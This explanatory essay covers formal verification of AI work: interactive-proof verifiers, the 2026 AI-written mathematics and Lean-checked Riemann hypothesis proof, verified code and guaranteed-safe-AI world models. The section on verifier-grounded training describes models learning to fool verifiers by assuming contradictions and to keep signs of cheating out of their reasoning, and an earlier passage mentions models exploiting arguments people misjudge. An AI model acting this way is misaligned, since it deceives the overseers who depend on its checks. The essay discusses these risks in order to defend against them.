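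With a soundness error of 1%, an accepted answer can still be less than 99% likely to be right. A model that is wrong about everything might get 1% of its answers accepted, and all of those would be wrong. The soundness error has to be small compared with how often the model is right. Repeating the test usually makes it small enough with little extra computation.

Verifiers of this kind exist for every yes-or-no question that a program can decide using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. These questions include many that nobody knows how to answer quickly, although the prover may need an impractical amount of time for them. They don't include questions such as whether a piece of advice is wise, for which nobody can write a verifier.

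One response is to train the verifier as well, as in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), which contrasts this approach with the hand-written verifiers of Amit and colleagues. But then the verifier is a neural network, and someone has to establish that no prover can fool it. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the verifier is a person who may make mistakes. The paper examines whether a guarantee limits wrong acceptances for every strategy the model might use, or only on average. A guarantee that holds only on average offers little protection if the model has learned which arguments people tend to get wrong.

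Verifiers also make models more capable. One of the two training methods that Amit and colleagues proposed rewards the model whenever the verifier accepts. Later researchers applied a version of this method, called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, to full-scale language models, and it is now widely used.

### The mathematics of 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in mathematics, written by an unreleased model. The next day it withdrew three of them. A sign error had invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code, though about 45% of the 722 did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog about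 Lean. OpenAI had warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 14 further papers that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics.

The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on about 9%. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro. One result, itself about undecidability, extends Matiyasevich's theorem about polynomial equations from solutions in whole numbers to solutions in fractions. There is no reason to attribute the unsolved problems to undecidability, since a proof may exist but be hard to find.

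A more famous result followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The 1859 hypothesis concerns the zeros of a certain function, and these zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced. It is equivalent to saying that a program that tests whole numbers one by one for a counterexample never stops, so the proof settles one case of the halting problem.

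*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) gathers early reactions. Alpöge had guided Claude for months, whereas most of OpenAI's results came from a single prompt. Alpöge published only the Lean code, about 17 million lines, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed full confidence in the proof on the basis of four checks:

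1. The formal statement is the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory have vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same proof file.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several checkers, including con-leche, accepted the proof. They worked from an exported copy, so that malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere.

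Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* reports a separate check of all 175,187 files. The theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out an extra assumption hidden in the 17 million lines.

These checks did not require understanding the proof or trusting Claude. Rubinstein's own explanation, a 265-page working draft written with the help of three AI systems, still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by a human author also appeared online. Torres notes that readers using AI models were reporting problems in it within hours.

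Checking a proof can take a lot of computing power and memory. In September 2026 an internal Anthropic model completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the last item on a well-known list of 100 theorems to formalise, as Xena's *FLT* (2026) announced. When Buzzard tried to compile the proof's 13 million lines, he ran out of memory and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

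### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

A checker establishes that a proof proves the statement written in the code, but not that the statement is the one people had in mind. Xena puts this question first among the things to ask about AI-written Lean code. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is at least 3. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that looks right and compiles but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

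An expert would spot that mistake at once. The Riemann hypothesis was also easy to check in this respect, because Mathlib already contained the necessary definitions. Other statements are much longer:

| Theorem or conjecture | What a reader must check to confirm the statement |
|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | A statement already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions, in an AI-generated library |
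| Hodge conjecture (statement only) | Code that relies on over 10,000 lines outside Mathlib |

The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification, but Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the groups carefully. He thinks the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. An error that made the theorem false would have blocked the proof, but an error can also weaken a theorem, making it easier to prove than the intended one.

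Of about 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its code covers only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but readers who hear that a paper comes with Lean code can easily assume that the code proves the main theorem. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics but fear that a rushed one would do lasting damage.

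Mathematics suits this kind of checking because mathematicians agree on what a prime number is, for example, and a wrong definition tends to clash with the many theorems that use it. Most of what people want from an AI system has no definition that has been tested in this way.

### Software with proofs

The same tools can check programs. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI system converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean. The new version passed the library's tests, and the system then proved it correct for every possible input. De Moura, who created Lean, writes that nobody had expected this to be possible yet.

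A proof that a program meets its specification is only as useful as the specification. For example, an obvious requirement for a compression program is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. A program that leaves every file unchanged meets this requirement. To exclude it, the specification must also restrict the format or size of the compressed file.

Sergiu Bursuc, Theodore Ehrenborg and colleagues measured how well language models could write verified code in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025). They collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked models for a program and a proof for each. The success rate was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust programs) and 27% in Lean. Dafny passes most of the proving to an automatic solver, so the model often has to supply only hints, like the one about i in the array example. In Lean, the model must usually write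 more of the proof itself.

VERINA, another benchmark from 2025, also tested whether models could write the specification. For about half of the tasks, the best model wrote one that was neither too weak nor too strong. Its proofs succeeded at the first attempt on fewer than 5% of tasks. These proof figures predate the zlib conversion and the proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, so they probably understate what models can do now. The specification figure may also be out of date, but a person still has to judge whether a specification matches what its user wants.

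In April 2026 the messaging service Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the organisation that develops Lean announced a bigger project to verify Signal's protocol and its Rust code. More than 100 million people rely on Signal, according to de Moura. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) argues that people can no longer review AI-written code as fast as it is produced, and that proofs are one of the few safeguards that can keep pace. The thesis describes several techniques for getting from a specification to verified code but does not claim to have fully solved the problem.

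A model rewarded each time a verifier accepts its code may learn to trick the verifier. For example, a program can assume something that is never true, and since everything follows from a contradiction, the verifier will then accept any claim about the program. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) therefore adds an audit that can overrule the verifier. It checks the submitted code rather than the model's reasoning, because models can learn to keep signs of cheating out of their reasoning.

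### Guaranteed safe AI

An AI system that acts in the world needs a proof about the consequences of its actions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes a way to get one using a world model, which describes how the system's surroundings respond to its actions, and a safety specification, which defines acceptable outcomes. A verifier then establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The result may be a proof or a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation.

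Suppose an AI system drives a robot around a warehouse, and the specification is that the robot never touches a person while moving. In the world model, the robot detects anyone within 4 metres, starts braking half a second later, and then slows by at least 2 metres per second every second. The verifier approves a speed only if the robot can always stop in time.

| Speed of robot | Distance it needs to stop | Distance a person walks towards it meanwhile, at 1.5 m/s | Total |
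|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.75 m | 1.5 m | 2.25 m |
| 2 m/s | 2 m | 2.25 m | 4.25 m |
| 3 m/s | 3.75 m | 3 m | 6.75 m |

If people stand still in the world model, the verifier approves a speed of 3 metres per second. The proof is correct, but the robot may still run into someone who is walking. If people can walk in the model, the verifier rejects even 2 metres per second.

Critics regard the world model as a weak point for this reason. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols and applies to the world only as far as the symbols describe it. Engineers have good descriptions of braking robots, but nobody has a comparable description of how a new molecule affects a human body or how millions of readers will respond to an article. A very capable system could do the most damage in cases like these.

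Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover only the effects that matter to the specification, in as much detail as the use demands. Where possible, the model should be conservative. If the warehouse's model allows for people running at 3 metres per second, the verifier still approves a speed of 1 metre per second. The system can also use a range of world models instead of one.

Caution works well in the warehouse because people can run only so fast. No similar limit is known for what a persuasive text might lead a reader to do. A model that allowed every conceivable reaction would be safe to rely on, but it would force the verifier to reject almost every text. Using several models helps if one of them is roughly right, but a probability calculated from them does not account for a danger that they all omit.

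The other main difficulty is writing the specification. The rule "never touches a person while moving" includes "while moving" because the robot would otherwise break the rule whenever someone leaned on it while it was parked. The rule still permits the robot to block a fire exit, and engineers can add rules only for cases they have thought of. A specification for a general assistant would have to define what counts as harm, deception or undue influence, and people disagree about these even in ordinary language.

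One reply is to begin where models and specifications already exist. In 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple, to develop tools for this approach and try them in areas such as power grids. The programme planned to have AI systems help write the models and specifications, and people review them. Results in mathematics from 2026 support the first half of that plan, since AI systems can now write and prove formal statements on a very large scale. The results are less encouraging for the review, because 5,600 lines of definitions in one of the best-understood parts of mathematics still needed a careful reading.

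Very little of this difficulty comes from computability. A device that correctly answered every question about whether a program halts could also determine whether any given statement has a proof, because a program that searches for a proof halts exactly when one exists. Models would no longer search for proofs that don't exist, and engineers would know when to give up on a design. But the device could not measure how fast people move in a particular warehouse or determine whether blocking a fire exit should count as harm.
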